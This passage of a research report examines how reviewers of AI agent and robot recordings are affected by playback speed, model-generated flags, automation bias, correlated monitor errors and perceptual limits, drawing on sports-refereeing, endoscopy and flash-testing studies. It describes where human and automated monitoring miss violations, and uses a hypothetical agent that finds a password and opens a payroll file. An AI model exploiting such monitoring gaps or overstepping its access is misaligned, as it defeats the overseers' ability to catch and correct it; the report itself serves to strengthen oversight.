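Mather and Breivik (2020) reached a different result in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, which tested 80 elite English officials on 60 incidents. They point out that Caruso and colleagues' football experiment used a single clip and viewers with no expertise. The officials called 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In slow motion, they judged yellow-card incidents less severely and red-card incidents more severely, which widened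 the gap between the two. They agreed with a panel of senior referees 55% of the time at both speeds.

The results may conflict because the researchers cut the clips differently. Spitz and colleagues showed the same stretch of play at both speeds, so the slow version took four times as long to watch. Mather and Breivik made every clip last six seconds, so their normal-speed clips showed six seconds of play, but their quarter-speed clips showed only the 1.5 seconds around the contact. Officials who watched at normal speed therefore saw more of the build-up, which could have affected their view of the player's intent, though neither study tested this.

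There is fairly good evidence that slow motion makes human actions look more intentional to ordinary viewers, but the evidence for elite officials is mixed. Few people who review AI systems have an elite referee's experience of judging conduct on video, so the results for ordinary viewers are probably the safer guide.

### Getting used to the wrong speed

People who watch slowed footage for a while begin to see it as normal. In *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, Mather, Sharman and Parsons (2017) showed participants videos of people walking along a high street or running in the London Marathon. After 30 seconds of slow motion, clips at normal speed looked too fast, and participants judged a slower playback speed to be natural. Thirty seconds of fast-forward had the opposite effect. Mather and Breivik put the change in apparent speed at up to 30%.

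This adaptation could contribute to the effect on intent. Once slowed movement looks normal, a one-second action may look like several seconds of action at an ordinary pace. In a blog post about Caruso and colleagues' study, the adaptation researchers therefore advise viewers to keep slow-motion clips as short as possible and avoid watching them repeatedly. A reviewer goes against this advice by replaying a suspicious moment ten times at quarter speed.

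Mather and Breivik also tested whether the order of the speeds matters. Officials who saw an incident in slow motion and then at normal speed judged its intent about the same as officials who saw the two clips in the opposite order, but they rated the contact as heavier. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has to use both speeds. However, each slow clip lasted only six seconds, compared with 30 seconds in the adaptation experiments.

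Fast playback could cause a similar problem. If a reviewer skims a recording at double speed and returns to normal speed when something looks suspicious, the action may at first seem unnaturally slow. No study described here tested whether this makes it look more deliberate.

Viewers can't be relied on to notice when a video plays at the wrong speed. De'Sperati and Baud-Bovy (2017), in *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match*, played a ten-minute clip to different groups at speeds from 12% below normal to 12% above. *Time and video speed perception* (2025), a review of this research, says participants had difficulty recognising the changes. Since some video players run files at the wrong speed, a reviewer could be watching slightly slowed footage without knowing it.

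### Football's rule

The International Football Association Board, which writes the laws of football, states in its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* that slow motion should in general "only be used for facts", such as where an offence took place, where one player touched another, or whether the ball went out of play. Under the protocol, officials should use normal speed to judge the intensity of an offence.

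For handball, officials can use slow motion to see whether the ball touched a player's arm, but should use normal speed to decide whether the contact was an offence. Under the protocol, the referee can usually rely on the video assistant's report for factual decisions, but should normally watch the replay in person for subjective ones, such as judging the force of a challenge.

The summary of video-review changes in IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* covers which decisions officials may review but doesn't mention playback speed. Spitz and colleagues recommend using only normal speed to judge the danger or intent of a tackle. But Mather and Breivik think IFAB could relax its restriction on slow motion, because it may help officials tell moderate offences from severe ones.

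### Judging an AI agent or a robot

A reasonable rule for AI review is to use slow or frozen playback to judge facts and normal speed to judge conduct, and to show the elapsed time in both cases. This rule is inferred from studies of human actors and may not hold for machines.

The case for normal speed is strongest when reviewers judge physical force. Suppose a robot arm moves 30 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, or 1.5 metres per second, before it hits a box. At quarter speed, the movement takes 0.8 seconds and looks like a gentle push at about 0.4 metres per second. The energy of a moving arm depends on the square of its speed, so a reviewer who took the apparent speed as real would underestimate the energy by a factor of 16. Normal speed gives her a better impression, and she can calculate the arm's speed from the elapsed time if she knows the distance.

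Slow motion's effect on judgements of intent might even reverse. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) showed 63 students films of robots, animations and action figures moving at roughly human speed, much slower or much faster. The students rated how intentional, conscious, thoughtful and intelligent each one seemed. Overall, they attributed more of a mind to figures moving at human speed than to slower or faster ones. Slowing a robot that already moves at a human pace could therefore make it look more mechanical. Yin and colleagues found that slow motion's effect on a product's appeal reversed when the advert used a non-human character.

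An AI agent can act on a computer much faster than a person, so slow motion might bring its actions closer to human speed and make them seem more deliberate. If an agent finds a password and opens a payroll file half a second later, the gap lasts two seconds at quarter speed and could look like hesitation followed by a decision. The agent may instead have planned the step minutes earlier, or the gap may be the time the file took to load. Half a second limits how much a person could have thought between the two actions, but a reviewer can't draw the same conclusion about an AI agent without knowing when the model chose the action.

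A reviewer watching at normal speed can't judge how the agent handled the permission window if it appears for only one frame, because she won't see it. She could first use slow or frozen playback to write down what appeared, what the agent clicked and how long each step took. She could then watch the whole episode at normal speed and use her notes to judge the agent's conduct. Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that seeing both speeds would reduce any bias without removing it. A company could go further by giving the notes and the normal-speed recording to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the slow version.

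Playback speed should also be consistent when a developer trains a model on reviewers' judgements. Suppose reviewers grade a robot's collisions as harmless, careless or reckless, and watch clips in slow motion only if a monitor has flagged them. If slow motion shifted their judgements as much as it did for Spitz and colleagues' referees, reviewers would call about 13% of the careless collisions reckless in flagged clips, but 6% in the others. The model would then receive harsher grades for the same behaviour when reviewers watched it in slow motion. When reviewers compare two clips, both should play at the same speed, and the developer should store that speed with the judgement.

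## Does it help when a second model flags what to look at?

Slow motion and frame-stepping take too long unless the reviewer knows where to look, and a second model can flag the spot. If it marks frame 137 in the permission window recording, she can check that frame instead of searching 300.

A company can show her these marks, or flags, in several ways:

- Flagged-only review shows her only the frames that the model flagged.
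- Overlay review shows her the whole recording with the flags drawn on it.
- Unaided-first review has her watch without flags and write down her findings before she sees the flags.

Her sensitivity depends on four shares. Let m be the share of events that the model flags, and c the share of correct flags that she accepts. Let h be the share of events she would find with no flags at all, and u the share of unflagged events she finds while flags are on the screen. Then her sensitivity is

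flagged-only: m × c

overlay: m × c + (1 − m) × u

unaided-first: h + (1 − h) × m × c

The last formula assumes that the events she misses are no harder for the model than the rest. Suppose h is 60%, m is 90% and c is 95%. Flagged-only review catches 85.5% of events. Overlay review catches 91.5% if she searches the unflagged parts as well as she would without flags, but only 85.5% if she stops searching them. Unaided-first review catches about 94% and requires two viewings. The extra viewing time in overlay review is therefore worthwhile only if u stays well above zero.

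### Seeing only what the software picked

Capsule endoscopy offers the best measurements, because software can pick suspicious images from the tens of thousands that a swallowed camera takes. In *Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images*, the software kept about a third of the images from 20 videos. Those images showed 702 of the 860 known lesions, so readers who saw only the selected images could find at most 82%.

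Two prospective trials used larger groups of patients. *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024) compared full readings with readings of AI-selected images in 133 patients at 14 European centres. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 242 patients at two British centres, where software cut the average examination from about 97,000 images to 15,000. Two experts read every case separately to provide the correct answers.

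| Study | Measure | Full video | Software's selection | Minutes per examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images*, experts | Share of lesions found | 34% | 73% | 53 → 37 |
| Spada and colleagues | Patients with a possible bleeding source found | 62% | 74% | 34 → 4 |
| Mushtaq and colleagues | Share of experts' diagnoses found | 85% | 95% | 38 → 18 |

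Part of these gains may have come from how readers saw the images. In the 20-video experiment, readers watched the full videos but saw the selected images as large still icons in a file browser. Mushtaq and colleagues let readers view up to 20 images a second in standard mode but at most 10 with the software. Slower viewing improves detection on its own, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the selection.

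Mushtaq and colleagues also report that the software improved specificity, the share of patients without a diagnosis whom readers correctly clear. But the paper reports a sensitivity of 96.5% for standard reading, which is impossible if readers missed 14.8% of the diagnoses. The sensitivity and specificity figures appear to be swapped. If so, the software raised sensitivity from 85% to 95% and left specificity at 96.5%.

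A stricter selection can make readers miss findings. In *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*, Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues (2026) retrospectively tested software that picks exactly 100 images from each examination. Across 1,374 examinations, readers reached a diagnosis in 27.5% from those images, compared with 36.0% from the full video. They found 64% of the active bleeding cases reported in the full readings, but only 20% of the tumours and 9% of the bulges. The study treated the full readings as correct, so a lesion that appeared among the 100 images but not in the original report counted as a false alarm.

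*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding* (Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight comparisons, including the one by Spada and colleagues. The software cut reading time by about 50 to 92%. An early version of one tool lowered sensitivity by 11 percentage points, but a later version roughly matched full reading. None of the eight studies measured whether patients were treated sooner or bled less often.

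The results vary because flagged-only review beats unaided review only when m × c is greater than h. Experts in the 20-video experiment found only 34% of lesions unaided, so even mediocre flagging would have helped them. They accepted about 89% of the lesions the software flagged (73 divided by 82). Trainees accepted only about 65%, so reviewers can still reject correct flags.

### The whole video with boxes

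Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, tested overlay review. Their software, SEE-AI, draws a box around anything that resembles one of eight kinds of lesion. They set it to draw a box whenever its confidence reached 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred false boxes to missed lesions. The experiment used 249 examinations from six Japanese hospitals:

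1. Two experienced doctors shared the readings in a crossover. One read examinations 1 to 125 with boxes and the rest without, and the other did the reverse. Each examination therefore got one reading of each kind, by different people.
2. The doctors always had the whole video of the small intestine. They moved through it by hand and didn't know the patient's history.
3. If both readings recorded a lesion, it counted as real. If only one did, a third doctor decided.

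With the boxes, doctors found 98.8% of the 1,550 confirmed lesions, compared with 86.4% without them. Their mean reading time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7. The largest gain was for angioectasias, swollen vessels that are often small and flat, where sensitivity rose from 61% to 97%.

A typical video had about 10,000 images, so the doctors went through roughly 9 a second without boxes and 12 with them. They missed less with the boxes, even though readers normally miss more when they speed up. The boxes probably helped most by drawing the doctors' eyes to features they could make out but would otherwise have overlooked.

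The doctors also had to ignore many boxes. SEE-AI drew 365,959, about 1,470 per examination, and 63% matched no confirmed lesion. At 13.7 minutes per examination, the doctors saw almost two boxes a second, yet they recorded very few false lesions. They could cope partly because SEE-AI can box the same lesion or bubble on many neighbouring images, and partly because they knew what bubbles and debris look like. Miyazono and colleagues warn that less experienced readers may find the boxes a burden. Reviewers of AI agents could have the same difficulty, because they may have no practice telling a new kind of violation from a harmless oddity.

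Software that marked suspicious areas also helped in a multicentre study of early cancer in the gullet, which Bencardino, Lodola and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*. It raised general endoscopists' sensitivity from 67% to 79% on videos recorded without any special focus on the diseased spots.

### What the SEE-AI readers did not find

When the doctors used SEE-AI, they watched the whole video but recorded only lesions that the software had marked with a box.

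There are two plausible explanations. With such a low threshold, the software may have drawn a box around almost everything worth finding, so the doctors had little left to find. Or the doctors may have stopped searching outside the boxes, in which case u was close to zero and they spent time on unflagged images without benefit. Miyazono and colleagues attribute the faster reading to doctors concentrating on the boxed areas, which fits the second explanation.

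Doctors reading with boxes missed 18 lesions that doctors reading without them found. Many of the 18 were partly hidden by bubbles or lay at the edge of the picture, where software also struggles. If most of them had no box, doctors were able to see them but missed them when boxes elsewhere competed for their attention, but the study doesn't report how many of the 18 the software had flagged. Deleting the boxes from some known lesions and counting how many of them doctors still found would test whether boxes draw attention away from unmarked lesions.

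The 98.8% figure may also overstate sensitivity, because the list of real lesions came from the same two readings it was used to judge, so it left out any lesion that both doctors missed. If there were 100 such lesions, sensitivity would be 93% with boxes and 81% without. Both figures would fall by the same proportion, so their ratio would not change. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that boxes help than that doctors using them miss almost nothing.

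The study also calls for some caution because Miyazono was one of the two readers and the group had developed the software. In addition, the paper doesn't specify whether the third doctor could see the boxes when settling disagreements. If he could, they may have influenced his decisions, and 211 of the confirmed lesions came only from readings with boxes.

### An unaided look first

Having the reviewer search unaided first should preserve what she can contribute, because no flag has yet directed her attention. None of these capsule studies had one doctor do both passes and combine the results, but the SEE-AI figures allow a rough estimate of the extra work involved.

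If a hospital already uses the boxes, adding an unaided reading of all 249 examinations takes about 74 hours, at 17.9 minutes each, and yields the 18 extra lesions, or one for every four hours of work. Adding a reading with boxes to an unaided one takes about 57 hours and yields 211 extra lesions, or one every 16 minutes. Whether four hours per lesion is too much depends on how much harm a missed lesion does. For an AI agent that handles payroll, detecting one more theft might justify four hours of review.

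The estimate uses two doctors, and one person doing both passes might do worse. She could hurry through the unaided pass because she knows the flags will follow. She could also be tired by the second pass, or abandon a correct finding because the model did not flag it. Locking her first answers would at least keep a record of what she found alone.

### Leaning on the flags

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. It is one reason u might fall, because a reviewer who trusts the model may treat the absence of a flag as proof that nothing happened. It can also make her accept false flags.

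Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the second effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded breast X-rays after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, and even very experienced radiologists graded only 46% correctly.

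A box around part of an image is a weaker suggestion than a grade, since it shows the doctor where to look and leaves the judgement to her. The SEE-AI readers rejected most boxes, so they did not accept the software's output blindly, but the boxes may have biased where they looked. Bencardino and colleagues note that studies of AI in endoscopy don't fully capture how doctors use such systems, which depends on both scepticism and automation bias.

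Automation bias is harder to correct when the reviewer can't check the flag herself, for example when a monitor flags a video as fake because it detects no pulse in the skin.

### Mistakes that models share

A company might add a second flagging model so that each catches what the other misses. The benefit depends on how far their misses coincide. If the models miss shares q₁ and q₂ of events, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

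q₁q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂)).

Suppose each misses 20% of events. If their misses are uncorrelated, they both miss the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same 12%. With perfect correlation, they miss the same 20%, and the second model adds nothing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

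Both papers tested mainly text, but video gives two models another reason to miss the same thing. If both receive the same one frame per second, neither will receive frame 137, even if different developers built them. Staggering their samples by half a second would double the chance that at least one of them receives it, from about 3% to 7%. The agent and its monitor can also make the same mistake. If both misread the small print in the permission window as "Share content", the agent will click "Allow" and the monitor won't flag it.

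### Losing the skill to work without flags

Flags may also change how well people later work without them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

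The 19 doctors were experienced, so lack of training doesn't explain the drop. But the study was observational, and doctors may have used AI for different patients. The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, so a heavier workload could have contributed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Doctors may have become less attentive because they expected software to help, and they might recover from that quickly.

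If a company's reviewers relied on flags to check AI agents, how much unaided skill they lost would depend on the kind of feature being flagged. Reviewers have little skill at catching windows that appear for only one frame, so they would lose little there. They have some skill at noticing that an agent acted without asking first, but months of clicking through flags would give them no practice at it. If the monitor then failed or a new type of violation appeared, they would be worse prepared than before.

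### Checking captions that a model wrote

A written description can also guide a reviewer's attention. Cen and colleagues had trained experts check model-written captions of clips that lasted about six seconds. Their procedure begins with an unaided look:

1. Experts label the clip's visual features, such as camera shake or a change of focus, from a list of about 200.
2. A model drafts a long caption from these labels.
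3. An expert compares the draft with the clip and writes a critique that lists what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption, and the expert revises the critique if errors remain.
5. A second expert checks the result. Annotators earn a bonus for work without errors, and reviewers earn one for correcting mistakes.

In one draft, the model described three skaters on an ice rink, but the expert counted four. In another, it said that a diver bent his legs, but he kept them straight. A person can find mistakes like these by looking, once she has a specific claim to check.

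The second check improved training. A model trained on the checked critiques picked the better of two captions 90% of the time, compared with 73% when it trained on critiques from before the check. When Cen and colleagues removed a necessary correction from the checked critiques, accuracy fell to 57%.

The method shifted work from writing to checking without saving time. Experts spent about 15 minutes on each six-second clip, or about 150 times its length. Untrained workers who wrote captions from scratch took the same time, though the experts' captions were almost four times as long. New annotators also needed one and a half to three months of paid training.

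The evidence for the captions' accuracy has a weakness similar to the SEE-AI study's. The project's own top annotators scored the final captions 5.0 out of 5 on every aspect, compared with 3.9 for the drafts. A detail missing from a caption could not lower its score if nobody in the project had noticed that detail. The initial labels provide some protection, because experts record important features before a fluent caption can influence them. But the model writes its draft from those labels, so agreement between them doesn't independently confirm either.

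### Judging a model that knows more

Scalable oversight research studies methods that help people judge AI systems more capable than they are. Flags and critiques, for example, direct a person's limited attention to the points that matter. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods on text questions and answers in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes.

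In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and then questioned a model whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have done better by accepting its answer every time. Their confidence in the model's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. Arguments for both sides did not improve accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that they helped on questions the model got wrong.

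In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone gave an initial answer and then saw the model's, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

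After researching the question, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not the claim was relevant to the final answer. Both experiments recorded an independent first answer, but people still moved towards the model's answer afterwards, so unaided-first review may not prevent this shift.

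Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but their results suggest that seeing the model's answer first helped little and may have made some good researchers do worse.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. The original success could have come partly from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer otherwise. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

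These experiments tested two simple methods with older models, so they don't rule out better methods. The answers were also hard to check, whereas a person who opens frame 137 can see in seconds whether a window is there. The results therefore probably apply better to flags about faint features, or about whether an agent's action was justified, than to flags about features that appear only briefly.

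### When a search becomes a check

The best argument for flags is that checking is often much easier than searching. At normal speed, a reviewer has almost no chance of reading a window that appears for a single frame, so a flag that leads her to the frame lets her read what she would almost certainly have missed. Her confirmation is also real evidence, because she could have opened the frame and found an ordinary desktop. The SEE-AI doctors checked flags in this way when they rejected the false boxes.

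However, a reviewer who checks only the places the model flags adds no evidence about the places it missed. This matters most for events that people catch better than models do, such as a warning displayed for half a second. If the flags stop her from searching elsewhere, these events will go unnoticed when she is the only one who would have seen them.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 recordings contain a violation, and a monitor flags 18 of them along with 50 clean ones. A reviewer can watch the 68 flagged recordings, clear the 50 and confirm the 18 much faster than she could watch all 1,000. The other 932 still contain two violations. If she skims those and approves them because they have no flags, the log will show that a person reviewed them, but her approval will add little evidence beyond the monitor's result.

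## Can measurement or a restricted input replace looking?

A flag shows a reviewer where to look, but she still has to confirm it with her own eyes. She can pause on a permission window that lasts one frame, but she can't see a pulse in someone's skin or a texture spread across an X-ray, even when she knows where to look. To depend less on her eyesight, a company can have software measure the feature and compare the result with a fixed limit, or it can restrict what the model receives or uses so that fewer features she can't see affect its output.

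### The test for dangerous flashes

Broadcasters already use measurement to find flashes that can trigger seizures. In 1997, 685 children in Japan went to hospital after a broadcast of the cartoon *Pokémon*. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) identifies the trigger as large red and blue fields that alternated 12 times a second. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76% of the people who had seizures had never had one before, so most had no reason to look away.

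Viewers could easily see flicker at 12 hertz, which is far below the critical flicker frequency. But a person who watches it without harm can't tell whether it would trigger a seizure in someone else. In 2007 the BBC showed a promotional video for the London Olympics, assuming that somebody had tested it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the BBC learned of the problem from viewers' calls, texts and emails.

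The main international criteria are in ITU's *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A flash is a rise in luminance followed by a fall, or the reverse. A sequence of flashes fails the test if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The bright and dark images differ by at least 20 candelas per square metre (cd/m², the unit of luminance). This applies when the darker image is below 160 cd/m². Above that, the limit is a contrast of 1/17.
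- Flashes that occur at the same time cover more than 25% of the screen.
- There are more than three flashes within one second.

A change to or from a saturated red counts as a flash whatever its luminance. Two other standards define saturated red as a colour in which red makes up at least 80% of the total red, green and blue light.

Products differ in their details, but software that applies these criteria has to do roughly the following:

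1. It converts each pixel's stored value to luminance. For ordinary video, this is about 200 × V^2.4, where V is the signal level from 0 to 1.
2. It compares frames and marks the areas that became brighter or darker by at least the limit.
3. It adds up the areas that changed in the same direction and checks whether they exceed a quarter of the screen.
4. It pairs each rise with the next fall and counts the pairs within every one-second stretch.

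Doing this by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes per minute of footage, according to Jordan and Vanderheiden. At 30 frames per second, that is one to two seconds per frame. Software has made the check routine, and an advert can't go on air in Britain without passing it, according to Clearcast's *Flash Checklist (PSE)*.

The permission window would pass easily, since it is a single flash and covers about 4% of the screen. If its pixels have a brightness of 100 on the 256-level scale, against 40 for the desktop, the formula gives luminances of 21 and 2 cd/m², a difference just below the limit. The software applies rules that were not written to find permission windows.

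### How much protection the flash test gives

Jordan and Vanderheiden cite an estimate that footage within the limits would endanger only 0.1% of the people who would respond to the most provocative flashing on a large television. They also report a figure for each limit separately. About 3% of photosensitive patients respond at three flashes a second. About 7% of people sensitive to full black-and-white flashing remain at risk when the brightness difference is 20 cd/m², and 39% of those sensitive to a full flashing screen remain at risk when only a quarter of it flashes. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.08%, close to the 0.1% estimate.

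That calculation treats the three risks as independent and seems to describe footage that sits at all three limits. But footage passes if it stays within any one of them. An intense black-and-white flash on 24% of the screen would pass, yet by the same figures endanger nearly 39% of sensitive viewers. The rules still appear to have helped. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that their introduction was associated with fewer seizures from television in Japan, though that doesn't prove the rules were the cause.

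Software that compares only neighbouring frames misses some flashes. In video at 120 frames per second, a rise of 24 cd/m² might take eight frames, or 67 milliseconds. Each frame is then only 3 cd/m² brighter than the last, so the software detects no flash, although a viewer sees one. Jordan and Vanderheiden propose counting any change that is complete within 66 milliseconds, but they had no epilepsy data on which to base that figure.

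Different methods miss different flashes. Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023) describes an algorithm that calculates the average luminance of each frame, picks out fluctuations at the risky rates and converts them to a score from 0 to 100. If the left half of the screen brightens as the right half darkens by the same amount, the changes cancel out in the average and the score is zero. When the algorithm runs during playback, it can also let the first few flashes through, since it has to detect them before it can dim them.

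Measurement also produces false alarms. Netflix warns that a shot of a sunset filmed through a row of trees from a moving car can fail.

A company that reviews AI agents could write a similar rule for brief features. For example, software could use frame differencing to report any area larger than 1% of the screen that appears and disappears within 200 milliseconds. This would catch the permission window without anyone watching the recording. It would also report harmless tooltips, and it would miss a permission window that stayed up for a second while the reviewer was looking elsewhere. Gaps like these can persist, as one did in the flash rules. Britain wrote its first guidelines after a noodle advert caused seizures in 1993, but guidelines did not cover red flashes until after the *Pokémon* broadcast.

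### Predicting what a viewer would see

A more general kind of measurement estimates whether a viewer would notice the difference between two videos. Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024), in *ColorVideoVDP*, describe one such program, which compares a test video with a reference:

1. It calculates how much light each pixel gives off on a particular screen, and how large the pixel looks from the viewer's distance.
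2. It separates the light into brightness and colour, into slow and fast changes, and into coarse and fine detail.
3. It multiplies the contrast in each part by a viewer's sensitivity to that kind of contrast. The window of visibility thus becomes a calculation for each part of the picture.
4. It reduces differences that texture would hide.
5. It combines the results into one score.

The fourth step uses the formula

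D = |C_test − C_ref|^p / (1 + M),

where the two Cs are the contrasts after the third step, M is the strength of the surrounding texture and p is a constant fitted to data. With p = 1 for simplicity, a contrast difference of 4 gives D = 4 on a plain background, where M is zero, but only D = 1 on a busy one where M is 3. Two identical videos score 10. A score one point lower means that 75% of people would prefer the reference.

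An auditor could use the program to decide how much weight to give a reviewer's report that nothing happened. She would copy the recording, replace frame 137 with frame 136 in the copy, and have the program compare the two versions, given the reviewer's screen and review speed. If the predicted difference is below what people can see, the reviewer's report is no evidence about the window. The comparison should cover only a second or so, because the program pools differences over all frames, and one brief change hardly affects the score of a long recording.

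This use is untested, and a prediction that the window is visible would be weak evidence that a reviewer would notice or read it. The program assumes that the viewer looks directly at every part of the picture, so it overestimates how visible a window in the corner is. It doesn't model eye movements or what draws attention, so it can't predict which features people will miss. It also predicts only whether people can detect a difference, which is much easier than reading a permission request.

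*Streaming across viewing conditions* (Hammou, Krasula and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 programs of this general kind against 25,762 judgements by 30 volunteers. The volunteers compared compressed videos from 1.1 and 2.2 metres away, on a bright and a dimmed screen. Sitting farther away and dimming the screen both hid flaws. With strongly compressed, low-resolution video, the best and worst viewing conditions differed by about two points, meaning that more than 91% of people would prefer one to the other. Two reviewers watching the same file at different distances or screen brightnesses may therefore not see the same flaws.

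Most of the programs fitted people's answers poorly. On the measure Hammou and colleagues used, a score of 1 means that a program's errors are no larger than the noise in the human data. The programs with a built-in model of contrast sensitivity scored between 2.7 and 3.5 for the effect of viewing distance. Several others did well once the researchers rescaled the video to imitate distance, but some widely used ones performed very poorly overall. The test covered compression and scaling flaws that last for a whole clip, so it doesn't show how well any program predicts the visibility of a single odd frame.

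Engineers mostly use these predictions to save data by discarding detail that viewers won't miss. For one animated clip, Hammou and colleagues found that a distant viewer with a dim screen needed 3 megabits per second to get the same apparent quality that a close viewer with a bright screen got at 24. A review platform that saved bandwidth this way would create another perceptual gap, because a reviewer who later leaned in or zoomed would be missing detail that the AI monitor may have received.

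### Making tiny movements visible

Motion magnification creates a new video that exaggerates movements too small to see. *GeoMag* (2026) lists uses in structural inspection, medicine and the analysis of fleeting facial expressions. The technique could make a faint feature clear enough for a reviewer to judge for herself.

The simplest method relies on how a moving edge changes the brightness of a fixed pixel. If I(x) is the brightness at position x and the edge moves by a small distance δ, the pixel changes by approximately

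δ × (slope of I at x).

Software isolates brightness changes in a video at a chosen rate, such as once a second for a pulse, multiplies them by a factor α and adds them back. An edge that moves by δ then appears to move by (1 + α) × δ. Suppose a wall sways by 0.02 pixels and the brightness at its edge changes by 50 levels per pixel. A pixel at the edge changes by one level, which nobody would notice. With α = 20, it changes by 21 levels, and the edge appears to move by about 0.4 pixels.

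The method also multiplies noise by the same factor. *Fractional-Order Adaptive Motion Magnification* (2026) points out that some noise always falls within the chosen range of rates. On a plain patch of wall the slope is zero, so real movement doesn't change the image there and the output is mostly amplified noise. A reviewer may see the patch shimmer and think something is moving.

More advanced methods shift edges instead of amplifying brightness, but they can produce ripples beside the edges and often require someone to choose the rate by hand. *GeoMag* reports that methods that learn from data give cleaner pictures. Even so, the smallest movements are about as large as the random variation in the light that reaches the camera, which, according to *GeoDiffMM* (2025), can bias magnification and produce unwanted motion. *Infused Suppression Of Magnification Artefacts For Micro-AU Detection*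 (2025) reports that these artefacts limit how far users can magnify small facial movements, especially in harder tasks.

A learned magnifier therefore raises the same concern as the AI enhancer in the Puloka case, since its output may look convincing and still be wrong. A reviewer can check for this by using the same settings to magnify something she knows is still, such as a wall behind the person. If the wall pulses as strongly as the face, the magnified pulse is not evidence of a heartbeat. She also has to suspect a pulse to choose the right rate, so magnification works better for checking a model's claim than for discovering what the model used. It doesn't help with the permission window, which is large and obvious once she has the right frame.

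### A ban that viewing can't enforce

European law prohibits some content because people don't consciously notice it. Under certain conditions, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban on February 4, 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*).

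One example in the guidelines closely resembles the permission window. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes it as images or text that flash up during video playback, technically visible but too brief for the conscious mind to register. The guidelines also mention pictures embedded in other pictures, according to the law firm Wiggin.

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a brief image breaks the law only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban on manipulative techniques can apply even without intent to manipulate.

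An inspector watching at normal speed can't enforce this rule, because the better a hidden image works as a subliminal message, the less likely she is to notice it. Software can do the first part of the job by listing every picture that stays up for less than, say, 60 milliseconds and differs strongly from its neighbours. Choosing the cut-off takes judgement, because the shortest time in which people can recognise a picture depends on what comes before and after it. The list would also include ordinary fast cuts and camera flashes.

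Measuring the video can't test the rest of the rule. To show that an image changed people's decisions, investigators would need something like an experiment in which one group watches the video with the image and another watches it without. A flash test only has to measure the screen because researchers had already worked out which flashes are dangerous, but there is no comparable list of hidden messages that impair decisions.

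### Showing the reviewer what the model received

A company can narrow the difference between the reviewer's input and the model's instead of measuring what she can't see. The simplest way is to save the frames the model received, at the size it received them, and show them to her as timestamped stills.

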